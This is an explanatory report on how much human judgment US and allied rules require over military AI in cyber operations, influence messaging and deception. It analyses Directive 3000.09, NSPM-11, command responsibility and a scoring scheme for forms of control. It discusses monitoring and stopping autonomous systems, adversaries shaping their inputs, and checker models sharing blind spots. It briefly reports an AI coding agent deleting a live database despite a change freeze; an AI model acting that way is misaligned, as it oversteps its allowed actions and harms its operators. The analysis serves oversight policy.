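# Human judgment over non-lethal military tasks: cyber operations, information operations and military deception

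## What these tasks are and which rules on human judgment cover them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in cyber operations, information operations and military deception, for tasks that don't involve firing a weapon. Software agents search military networks for intruders, language models draft messages for foreign audiences, and audio and image generators can supply the false signals that a deception plan depends on. Somebody has to authorise each of these kinds of work, but most of the public argument about how much that person should decide has concerned weapons that pick their own targets.

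A cyber operation uses computer code or network access to defend, spy on, disrupt or damage systems. Breaking into an adversary's supply database and locking the clerks out for a night is a cyber operation, and so is detecting the break-in and removing the intruder.

An information operation is a military effort to change what a chosen foreign audience believes or does. US forces call this kind of messaging military information support operations (MISO), formerly psychological operations. One example is a series of short videos for enemy conscripts on how to surrender safely, and everything in them may be true.

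Military deception means making an adversary's decision-makers believe something false and act on it to their disadvantage. For example, an army might park dummy tanks and transmit fake radio traffic in the north while it prepares to attack in the south. The deception is aimed at a handful of commanders and works only if they move their troops in response.

One operation can belong to two of these groups. Planting a false order in a headquarters' mail system is both a cyber operation, because of its method, and a deception, because of its purpose. The overlap matters for the rules because the main American exclusions depend on the tool used, not the commander's purpose.

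"Non-lethal" describes the direct effect of such an operation. Code that shuts down a power station kills nobody directly, but patients may die in a hospital whose generator then fails. A message about safe roads can lead families to take a road that artillery hits the next morning. A good decoy draws fire toward anyone living near it. Much of the danger comes from spillover, meaning effects on people, systems or countries outside the operation's aim, and a reviewer cannot judge that danger from the label "non-lethal".

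### Forms of human control

Human judgment here means a decision by an accountable person who has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. For the operation as a whole, that person is the approving authority, meaning the commander or official who may lawfully authorise it and is accountable for it. Other people may make smaller decisions, and a commander can arrange their role in several ways.

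An AI system guarding a military network might find a server behaving as if an intruder controlled it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot cut the server off until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system cuts it off by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under pre-authorised limits, an officer sets bounds beforehand on targets, effects, duration and spread, and the system acts alone within them. Those bounds might let it isolate any office laptop for up to four hours, but no server and nothing on an allied network.

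The arrangements differ mainly in when the person decides, and none of them guarantees judgment. An officer in the loop who approves two hundred isolations an hour is exercising very little judgment. A human on the loop can reconnect a server, but may be able to halt an information operation only after it has had its effect, because nobody can unsend a video that a million people have seen. Setting limits in advance lets the officer decide while there is time to think, but the result depends on how well the officer foresaw what the system would encounter.

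States have never agreed on phrases such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" as legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches human in the loop to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and human on the loop to its "operator-supervised" ones. The fit is loose because a semi-autonomous missile may time its own launch and steer itself once an operator has selected the target, so the person approves the target but not every later step.

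A single machine can also belong to either class. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. With software too, a reviewer cannot tell which form of control a unit uses just by knowing which model it has bought.

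### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The best-known rule in this field is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets requirements for people who build, buy and use weapon systems with autonomous functions. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters at the time that the new text was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

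The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers any force applied by a weapon system with autonomous functions, whether lethal or non-lethal, kinetic (roughly, by impact or blast) or non-kinetic (paragraph 1.1.a(3)). This scope is wider than many accounts suggest. Being non-lethal does not exempt a weapon, so the directive covers, for example, one that chooses which vehicle engines to stall with radio energy.

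The central requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a, is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop. The phrase "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting.

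The sub-clauses supply some of the missing content. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. These are in effect pre-authorised limits. The operator's display must show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology. Paragraph 1.2.b also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the system to act with care and obey the law of war.

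The glossary's definition of a "specific target group" would also help anyone writing limits for a cyber operation. An operator may select such a group, for example a particular flotilla, and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to engage it. A model of tank does not count, because it is a type and not a set of identified objects. By analogy, on the directive's logic, a limit that lists eleven named machines selects a target group, but one that permits action against any router of a certain make does not. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive and it is unclear whether the original approval still holds. A network whose machines change overnight would pose the same problem.

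Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 1.2.d(4) of the directive waives this review for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The engine-stalling weapon therefore does not need the senior review, but it must still meet the human-judgment standard.

### What the exclusions leave out

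Paragraph 1.1.b lists what the directive does not cover, including mines, unguided munitions, autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and systems that are not weapon systems. Together, the last three exclude most of the work described above.

The directive, the Pentagon's best-known standard on human judgment, does not apply to cyber operations. None of its requirements cover an AI agent that chooses which of an adversary's machines to disable, even if the damage equals that of a bomb. Its cybersecurity provisions are about protecting weapons from hackers. Operators must still follow the law of war and separate approval rules for cyber operations.

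Since 8 September 2026, a newer Pentagon instruction has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions in the department's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers how developers write code, not what operators do with it. Directive 3000.09 does not require similar human approval for an AI-run intrusion.

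The rule on "human judgment over the use of force" does not cover information operations, because a language model that writes and posts messages is not a weapon system and persuasion is not a use of force. If an unarmed drone drops leaflets, the exclusion for unarmed platforms also applies.

Whether the directive covers a deception task depends on the equipment used. It doesn't cover an uncrewed boat that imitates a warship's radar signature, because the boat is an unarmed platform. It also doesn't cover software that invents radio traffic, which is not a weapon, or false files planted on a server, which involve a cyberspace capability. It does cover an armed drone flying a feint, but only for the force the drone might apply, not for the false impression it creates. The directive mentions decoys and spoofing as things an enemy might use against an American weapon.

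Some analysts want to narrow these gaps. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Adopting this view as policy would bring much of the software used in headquarters under the rules. It would do little to bring in a persuasive video or a dummy tank, because neither leads to a strike by the side that made it.

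### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews afterwards. No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026.

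That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pentagon could have updated the directive without publishing it. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, as Bloomberg reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new command for unmanned systems on 2 December and didn't mention a new directive, but that may only be because it was outside the scope of her story. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and outsiders can't tell from public documents whether its exclusions will survive.

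Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 asks for an update that keeps pace with AI and respects the chain of command, but it contains no instruction to widen or narrow the exclusions. The memorandum has no clause on offensive cyber operations, foreign influence or deception. Section 3(c) may matter more for these tasks, since it orders a governance policy, also within 90 days, for AI in national security systems generally. Section 3(d) calls for a classified annex, which could contain rules on these tasks.

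The memorandum's provisions on human control emphasize accountability. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting its obligations on civil liberties and privacy. AI must also be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition describes a human on the loop, and no clause requires a human in the loop.

Section 3(f) of the memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The Biden administration issued the earlier memorandum in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The 2024 framework published alongside it called for extra safeguards on high-impact uses, including malicious software that AI can rewrite without human oversight in ways that risk uncontrolled spread. Few published American rules have dealt so directly with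 autonomy in cyber operations. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, attacks the new memorandum for removing guardrails. The complaint has substance on this point, unless the policy due under section 3(c) restores the safeguard.

The April doctrine suggests the same. It describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts can both be true for now, because the doctrine's passage on monitoring is about the future and the official did not define "critical". Earlier public editions of the doctrine covered non-lethal effects as well as strikes, so a move towards monitoring could extend to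 cyber and information work without any change to Directive 3000.09.

That leaves the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, to cover all three tasks. Under these principles, personnel should exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they use, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Few staff work on such principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The responsible office had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

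The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the document containing those tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction". The sample is small, and the tasks named in the coverage are targeting, surveillance and tactical decisions, so the survey is indirect evidence at best about cyber and influence work.

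### Instruments that reach beyond weapons

Several other instruments address military AI as a whole and so can take in all three tasks.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What it provides on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (US-led, 2023) | No. States endorse it as a political commitment. | Use within a responsible human chain of command; senior oversight of high-consequence uses; training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking |
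| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (December 2024) and its follow-up of December 2025 | No. The Assembly makes recommendations to states. | International law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle; no rule that a person must approve a given act |
| JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (UK, 2024) | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence. It is a departmental directive and not a statute. | Clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems, with defined means of human control throughout their lives |
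| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (2021, retained in the 2024 strategy) | No. Allies have made a political commitment. | Appropriate judgment and care; clear human responsibility; the ability to disengage or deactivate a system |

JSP 936 is the only one of the four that a superior can enforce as an order. The rest depend on governments writing their own rules to match. All four cover a wide range of activities but specify little procedure. A commander who set limits on Monday, let an AI system post messages all week and read the log on Friday could probably claim to have complied with all of them. The Political Declaration comes closest to a rule a reviewer could apply, because it bases senior oversight on the consequences of a use, not on whether a weapon is involved. An operation against a power grid would clearly require that oversight. A surrender leaflet probably would not, and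 officials could reasonably disagree about a forged video of a foreign president.

The treaty talks in Geneva are unlikely to settle such cases. The talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, as was the review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Outlook India.

### What AI suppliers allow

The companies that supply the models add their own conditions. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Military cyber and influence work was not the main issue. According to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), an appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

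Suppliers' published terms cover the other tasks unevenly. Anthropic's exceptions for government customers, as described in June 2024, allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. The word "malicious" does not make clear whether the ban includes an intrusion that a commander has lawfully ordered. The red lines OpenAI announced for its Pentagon agreement in February 2026 concerned mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, with no separate line for offensive cyber operations or foreign influence. Both statements predate NSPM-11, and general terms of use are a poor guide to what a classified contract permits today.

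The memorandum seeks to limit supplier restrictions. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 3(b) orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. An approving authority therefore cannot assume that a ban in a supplier's public terms will stop an improper influence campaign.

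## Deciding which tasks need a human decision

The published rules don't specify the form of human control for most of these tasks, so an approving authority often has to choose it task by task. People who favour a human decision usually give five reasons: the law uses terms that need judgment, a system cannot weigh political consequences, some effects cannot be undone, a machine repeats its errors at scale, and somebody must answer for the result. Some of these reasons require a person to approve each act, while for others, limits set in advance or even a second machine would be enough.

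### What a human decision adds

Much of the relevant law depends on terms that nobody can apply without knowing the facts. A state may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that most states reserve "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by scale and effects, while the United States applies the term to any use of force. Two allied systems could therefore receive identical data about an intrusion and give opposite answers on whether to respond with force, even if each correctly applied its own government's reading.

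Influence work has a similar difficulty. International law forbids states from coercing each other over matters such as their political systems, but it does not define coercion. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding account of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took coercion to mean forcing a state to act against its will, which excludes propaganda. A minority thought depriving the state of control over the matter was enough. Lawyers could argue either way about whether false notices telling foreign voters where to vote are coercive.

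These points support having a human decide once the facts are known, but lawyers can sometimes make the legal assessment earlier. Haataja argues that planners generally know the expected effects of an offensive operation in advance and can design the system to stay lawful. They lack that advantage with an automatic "hack-back", in which software counterattacks by itself, because the software would have to classify the incident and choose the scale of the response immediately. Haataja is a little too confident about planned operations. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that a commander may struggle to predict how a weapon will behave inside an unfamiliar private network.

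Even if the law were clear, calling a serious cyberattack an armed attack would still be a political choice, because the government that suffers it weighs strategy and diplomacy first. A system might estimate how likely an ally is to protest at the response, but no data can settle how much protest the response is worth. Ghanem (2026) makes a related point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security. An automated check compares a result with a written requirement, and only the requirement's owner is entitled to decide whether it is the right one. The owner may well decide badly, but Ghanem's claim is about who has the authority to decide. By that standard, a person must decide when a requirement is written or changed, which a commander can do without reading every message the system sends.

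The third reason, irreversibility, affects when a person must decide. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant's network had no internet connection, so the operators could not reach the worm once it was inside and had to make all their judgments before releasing it. Ghanem describes a smaller case from 2025, in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The damage was limited because the company recovered the data from a snapshot. Human approval doesn't make an act easier to undo, but it creates a pause in which somebody may notice a mistake.

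Suppose a language model puts a false claim into 10 per cent of its draft messages, and a second model, used as a checker, misses 10 per cent of the false claims that testers plant. If the two models' failures were unrelated, 1 per cent of all messages would go out with a false claim, or 100 in a run of 10,000. But a checker trained on similar material may tend to miss the same false claims that the first model makes. If it misses half of them, 500 messages with false claims go out.

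Ghanem gives the general formula, in which b is the chance that the first system errs on a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses that error, E is an average over cases and Cov is covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

P(undetected error) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

In the example, the first term is 0.01 and the covariance adds 0.04. Ghanem cites a 2026 preprint in which researchers combined programs from five AI models by majority vote. Reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' failures had been unrelated. The preprint tested code, and the size of the effect may not carry over to messages.

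People share blind spots too. In a classic experiment that Ghanem also cites, 27 programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. So the scale argument shows that a different kind of check is needed, but not that the check must be a person. A fixed list of forbidden network addresses will catch some errors more reliably than a tired officer, though it will not catch a message that is accurate and deeply insulting.

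### Who answers for the result

A commander who uses an autonomous system intending a war crime, or knowing that one will follow, is directly liable. Liability is harder to establish when the system selects a civilian target the commander neither intended nor foresaw. For such cases, Buchan and Tsagourias propose using command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes commanders for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly, though judges disagree about what that requires.

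Buchan and Tsagourias treat the autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate because, much like a soldier, it works within a system of orders and supervision. Effective control then depends on whether the commander can direct, monitor and stop the weapon. That control is in doubt when the commander loses contact with the weapon inside a closed network, and it ends when the weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the command framework.

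They set a demanding standard for what a commander should know. A commander cannot use a lack of technical expertise as an excuse, and must scrutinise what the system reports. If the system mistook a civilian network for a military one during an exercise, the commander should have known that it might do so again. Reasonable prevention includes testing, limits on time and area, a list of protected targets and real-time supervision. If a weapon is running on an enemy network, out of the commander's reach, and what it is about to do would be a crime, the commander may even have to warn the enemy.

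*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) rejects the analogy between weapons and subordinates because control over a weapon differs from authority over a person, and because command responsibility requires an underlying crime by a subordinate whom a court could punish. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise observes that international criminal law has largely assumed human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control. The objection seems the stronger reading of existing law, since criminal courts are wary of analogies that widen liability. The two sides differ less in practice than they appear to, because *A Weapon is No Subordinate* accepts the doctrine as a guide to a superior's supervisory duties.

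Neither side's argument applies to most information operations or military deception. A false radio call that sends an army up the wrong valley is not normally a war crime, and neither is a misleading social media post. The authority who approves such work is held accountable mainly through military discipline, domestic law and legislative oversight. Written limits give investigators the order or rule they need to judge the conduct against.

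State responsibility is simpler in principle, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Haataja treats autonomous cyber capabilities as tools that people use, with no legal standing of their own, and says that their lawfulness depends mostly on the nature and extent of their effects in another state. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a wrongful act by blaming its software. If an information operation merely persuades, there may be no unlawful intervention for the state to answer for, because the majority view in the Tallinn Manual is that persuasion is not coercion.

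It is unclear whether an "accountability gap" remains if the person who set the limits stays liable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem as a "responsibility gap". As a learning system's behaviour comes to depend on its own training, people lose the control over it that they would need to be fairly blamed. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) adds that opaque systems make it harder to find the cause of a failure and to give victims a remedy.

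An officer who set careless limits, or ignored signs that the system was breaking them, is at fault, so there is no real gap in responsibility. If the officer took care and the system still did harm, possibly nobody is guilty. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander who assessed the information reasonably, but wrongly, escapes liability. So does a well-trained soldier who makes an honest mistake, though the state may still owe a remedy.

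Responsibility for a system can also become unclear when command changes hands. International courts have generally required a commander to be in control when the crime occurs, so an officer who inherits a system may not be liable for what it did under a predecessor. But Buchan and Tsagourias think the successor should have a duty to reprogram or withdraw it. A unit can avoid much of this doubt by requiring each new commander to sign the standing limits.

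The worse problem is an officer who is formally liable but never understood what the system could do. Ghanem argues that accountability works partly in advance, because people choose more carefully when they expect to justify their choices. This requires that they have the information and authority to choose otherwise. Criminal law also gives commanders an incentive to stay uninformed. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a court cannot infer that a commander knew of a coming crime from reports that were incomplete or unintelligible. The "should have known" standard partly corrects this by imposing a duty to seek information, but an auditor should still be suspicious of a unit that never asked for readable logs.

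### The case against waiting for approval

Some threats move too fast for a human to approve each response. Ray, Forgey and Mathias (2020), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions*, quote Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisition chief, on approving each shot against a barrage of artillery shells: "There are not enough men to put in the loop". A network under automated attack presents the same problem. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024).

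In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) argues that policy on human judgment over force rests on outdated assumptions about available time and on too much faith in people. The paper opens with an imagined attack on a destroyer whose crew has set its air-defence system to require permission before firing. The crew has less than five seconds to respond when the alarm sounds.

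Montgomery's real example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Investigators later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft's civilian identification signal and steady climb. The crew, who were in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, had misread the data and classified the airliner as a fighter. Montgomery suggests that the people aboard might have lived if the crew had relied on the system.

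Automated systems also do some of this work well. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 US government competition, systems running without human interaction found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real code. Requiring approval for each step would have slowed them for little obvious benefit. Delays in information operations can also be deadly. If a false rumour spreads that a safe evacuation road is mined, families may take a dangerous road before anyone approves a correction.

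This argument is strong for some tasks and weak for others, depending mostly on who controls the timing. When an intruder is copying files, the defender has to respond at the intruder's pace. A planner can choose when to disrupt a power company, and staff preparing a deception may have weeks. Montgomery's paper is about lethal self-defence, where the enemy usually chooses the moment.

The accident record is mixed too. The captain of USS Sides, 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes and with a less advanced radar, judged the same airliner to be no threat. Montgomery also recounts the opposite error in Iraq in 2003, when the Patriot air-defence system misidentified coalition aircraft as incoming missiles and its crews had learned to trust the software. In the first 30 days it engaged nine ballistic missiles in airspace where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Three friendly-fire incidents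 followed, two with casualties, and commanders then required a human decision before the system fired.

The Vincennes is good evidence against relying on hurried approval by people under stress, and Patriot against trusting a machine outside the conditions its designers expected. An officer who sets limits beforehand can guard against both problems, provided the limits include a test for when conditions have changed. This is compatible with Martell's position, since he also said that a responsible person who understands the technology's boundaries would always be accountable for deploying it.

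### Turning the arguments into questions

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that debates about military AI should address particular systems and uses, because a criticism of one often does not apply to another. An approving authority would therefore score each action separately rather than a cyber tool as a whole, since the same tool may both rank alerts and disconnect a server.

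Ghanem offers five criteria for an action:

- Consequence: how severe is the harm if the action is wrong?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo it, and how quickly?
- Time-criticality: is the time available shorter than a competent person needs to review it?
- Verifiability: can something independent of the acting system check the result?
- Adversarial exposure: can an opponent shape what the system sees, or does the action alter the system's own training or safeguards?

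Ghanem ranks reversibility first, because the damage from a mistaken but reversible action can be repaired. A task is time-critical if the action is needed sooner than a person can judge it, however urgent the work feels. If an intruder needs two minutes to copy a database and a competent analyst needs five to judge the alert, the analyst can't approve each action in time. The remaining options are to let the machine act within pre-authorised limits or not to let it take the action at all.

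Two further questions matter in military work. Does the action depend on a legal term that someone must apply to facts not yet known when the limits are set? Would a foreign government, an ally or the public react strongly if they learned of the action? If the answer to either is yes, that should only tighten control over the action, and a more senior person should usually decide.

Ghanem's rule for combining the five criteria translates fairly easily into forms of control. A system may run unwatched only if its action is minor, quick to undo, independently checkable and hard for an adversary to manipulate. If the action fails just one of these conditions, the system may act within pre-authorised limits while a person watches and can stop it. The same applies if there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or checkable. If there is time, a person should approve beforehand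 any action that is serious or hard to undo. The system should only advise if nobody can check the result independently and either the stakes or the adversary's influence is high.

An urgent action that can't be reversed or checked therefore never qualifies for automatic execution. The system may still advise, but Ghanem would not let it carry out an action that falls outside the limits and cannot wait for approval. Most hack-backs are actions of this kind, because the original attack may have come through an innocent company's servers.

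### Five tasks scored

The scores below are illustrative. Ghanem wrote the criteria for software security and warns that consequence would need separate treatment for systems with physical effects, so the last three rows are furthest from the criteria's intended use. High reversibility and high verifiability favour autonomy, while high consequence and high exposure count against it.

| Task | Consequence | Reversibility | Time-criticality | Verifiability | Adversarial exposure | Legal judgment | Political visibility | Form of control |
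|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering malicious mail on one's own network | Low | High | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | Pre-authorised limits, with checks on a sample |
| Isolating one's own server | Medium | High, if staff have tested restoration | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Pre-authorised limits; otherwise human in the loop |
| Replying to foreign social-media users | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High | Human in the loop for each reply |
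| Broadcasting false radio traffic | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Human in the loop for the plan and scripts; limits on timing |
| Disrupting a foreign power company | High | Low | Low | Low | High | High | High | System advises; a senior commander decides |

The mail filter handles too many messages for staff to approve each one, and they can release a wrongly held message within minutes. Staff should still monitor the filter, because attackers write some of the mail it judges. The reversibility score assumes the filter quarantines messages. If it deletes them instead, the score drops and the case for autonomy weakens. A reviewer at an intelligence headquarters might also rate the consequence higher, since a warning from an unknown informant can look like a scam.

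Ghanem's conditions can overlap here. A sceptic who rates verifiability low could apply the rule that the system should only advise, while a colleague points out that the action is urgent and reversible. The accountable person has to set and record the thresholds, as Ghanem requires.

The argument about isolating the server automatically is mostly about restoration. Ghanem would allow automatic isolation of a live machine if staff have tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise require approval. But isolating a server that schedules medical evacuations could do more harm than isolating one that holds training slides, even if both are restored in ten minutes. An adversary might also make a healthy server look infected so that the defenders isolate it themselves. One reasonable reviewer would exclude critical servers from automatic isolation by name, while another would include them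 with a shorter time limit because intruders want them most.

Social-media replies score badly, even though they look harmless, because deleting a post does not remove the screenshots, users can bait the system into saying something foolish, and no independent test shows that a reply is apt. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the volume of replies. A reviewer worried about the evacuation-road rumour could let the system answer questions about safe routes or medical aid with a few replies written and approved beforehand, but require a person to approve anything newly composed. A stricter reviewer would object that a prepared reply can become false overnight, and would put an expiry time on it.

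Planners have time to consider false radio traffic before sending it, but they cannot make an enemy commander stop believing it afterward, and it may draw fire onto a village. Somebody must also judge whether the script is a ruse, which is a deception that the law of war permits, or perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying his trust in legal protection. A faked call from a medical convoy would immediately raise that question. Reviewers would probably agree that a person must approve the plan, but disagree about whether to approve each transmission or the whole plan at once. Approving each transmission may disrupt the rhythm that makes the traffic seem real, while under a single approval the system may keep transmitting after refugees have moved into the area. A middle course is for a person to approve the scripts and let the system choose the timing, with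 a rule that civilian movement can trigger a stop.

Few reviewers would let a system decide by itself to disrupt a foreign power company. Whether the company is a lawful target, and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, depends on facts about hospitals and water pumps that the attacker may not know well. Some of that harm, such as a patient's death, would be permanent even if power were restored. Reviewers would differ more about what the code may do by itself after a human approves the operation, particularly if the operators may lose contact with it, as they did with Stuxnet. Some might accept further automatic steps against named machines until a fixed hour, while others might refuse the operation unless somebody can stop it at any point, even if this rules out some targets.

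Ghanem reserves certain decisions for people whatever the scores, including changing the limits, accepting the remaining risk and replacing a model. A score applies only to the system that was scored, so when a supplier replaces the model behind the mail filter, someone has to score even that task again.

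## Authorising and supervising a cyber operation

Suppose a commander wants to lock an enemy army's clerks out of their supply database for one night, so that fuel reaches the front too late for the next day's battle. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, would navigate the network and lock the clerks out. The approving authority must first settle the operation's purpose and legal basis, the target and its owner, the expected effect, the likely spillover, the intelligence its own side might lose through the intrusion and the enemy's probable response. The answers shape the agent's limits, how it is supervised and how it can be halted. Staff rarely settle these questions in one pass, because an unexpected finding about who owns a server can make them reconsider the purpose.

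### Purpose and legal basis

The purpose must be narrow enough for the reviewer to judge the later answers against it. Permanently wiping the database and its backups would satisfy an order to "degrade enemy logistics", and an agent might well interpret the order that way. An order to stop fuel requests from one depot between 22:00 and 06:00 leaves the agent less room for interpretation, and the reviewer can use it to judge how much harm the operation could justify.

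In the United States, section 394 of Title 10, the part of the federal code on the armed forces, lets the secretary of defense conduct cyber operations once the proper authority has approved them, including secret operations and operations outside areas of fighting. Since 2018 it has classed secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the covert action rules that require a written finding by the president. In *Pentagon cyber chief*, Otto (2026) reports that Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, traces the department's present posture to the authorities it gained in 2018.

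Section 394 doesn't specify who gives the approval. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in August 2018. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* says it let the Pentagon and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, which is a little too broad because the president still sets the bounds. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and CyberScoop reported in 2022 that a revision would keep most of the delegated powers. The memorandum's text is secret and no successor is public, so outsiders can't tell exactly which operations a commander may approve today.

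The operational chain runs from the president through the secretary to the commander of Cyber Command. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that her post supervises cyber policy and the readiness of cyber forces but has no authority over operational matters. Her office can influence the rules for the database operation but cannot approve the operation itself.

Congress usually learns of a cyber operation afterwards. Section 395 of Title 10 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation qualifies if it targets a foreign terrorist organisation, or a country with which US forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and if staff rate at least one of several risks as medium or high: collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or unwanted detection.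 The secretary can add other operations. Covert actions are exempt, as are exercises that every affected country has agreed to. Locking the database would therefore need no 48-hour notice during an acknowledged war, but probably would a month before it.

The Pentagon's 2026 cyber strategy may change how often commanders use these powers. In early September Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described it as the department's first overarching cyber framework since 2023. Officials want to routinely plan cyber tools alongside airstrikes. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but did not describe them. Politico's sources, cited in ECO's *Pentágono quer reforçar operações de ciberespionagem com empresas privadas* (2026), say drafts also encourage using contractors in offensive operations under close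 supervision. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the White House had already promised in its own strategy, released in March, to use "the full suite" of offensive and defensive operations.

None of these previews describes a change in who approves an operation or when Congress is told. But pressure to delegate approval is likely to grow. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations far exceeded supply, according to Otto. The Navy wants offensive tools that crews can launch from their own ships, partly to avoid waiting for a central team's help, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Seeks Edge Offensive Cyber Capabilities from Industry*. A fleet commander who has such a tool on board will probably ask for the authority to use it.

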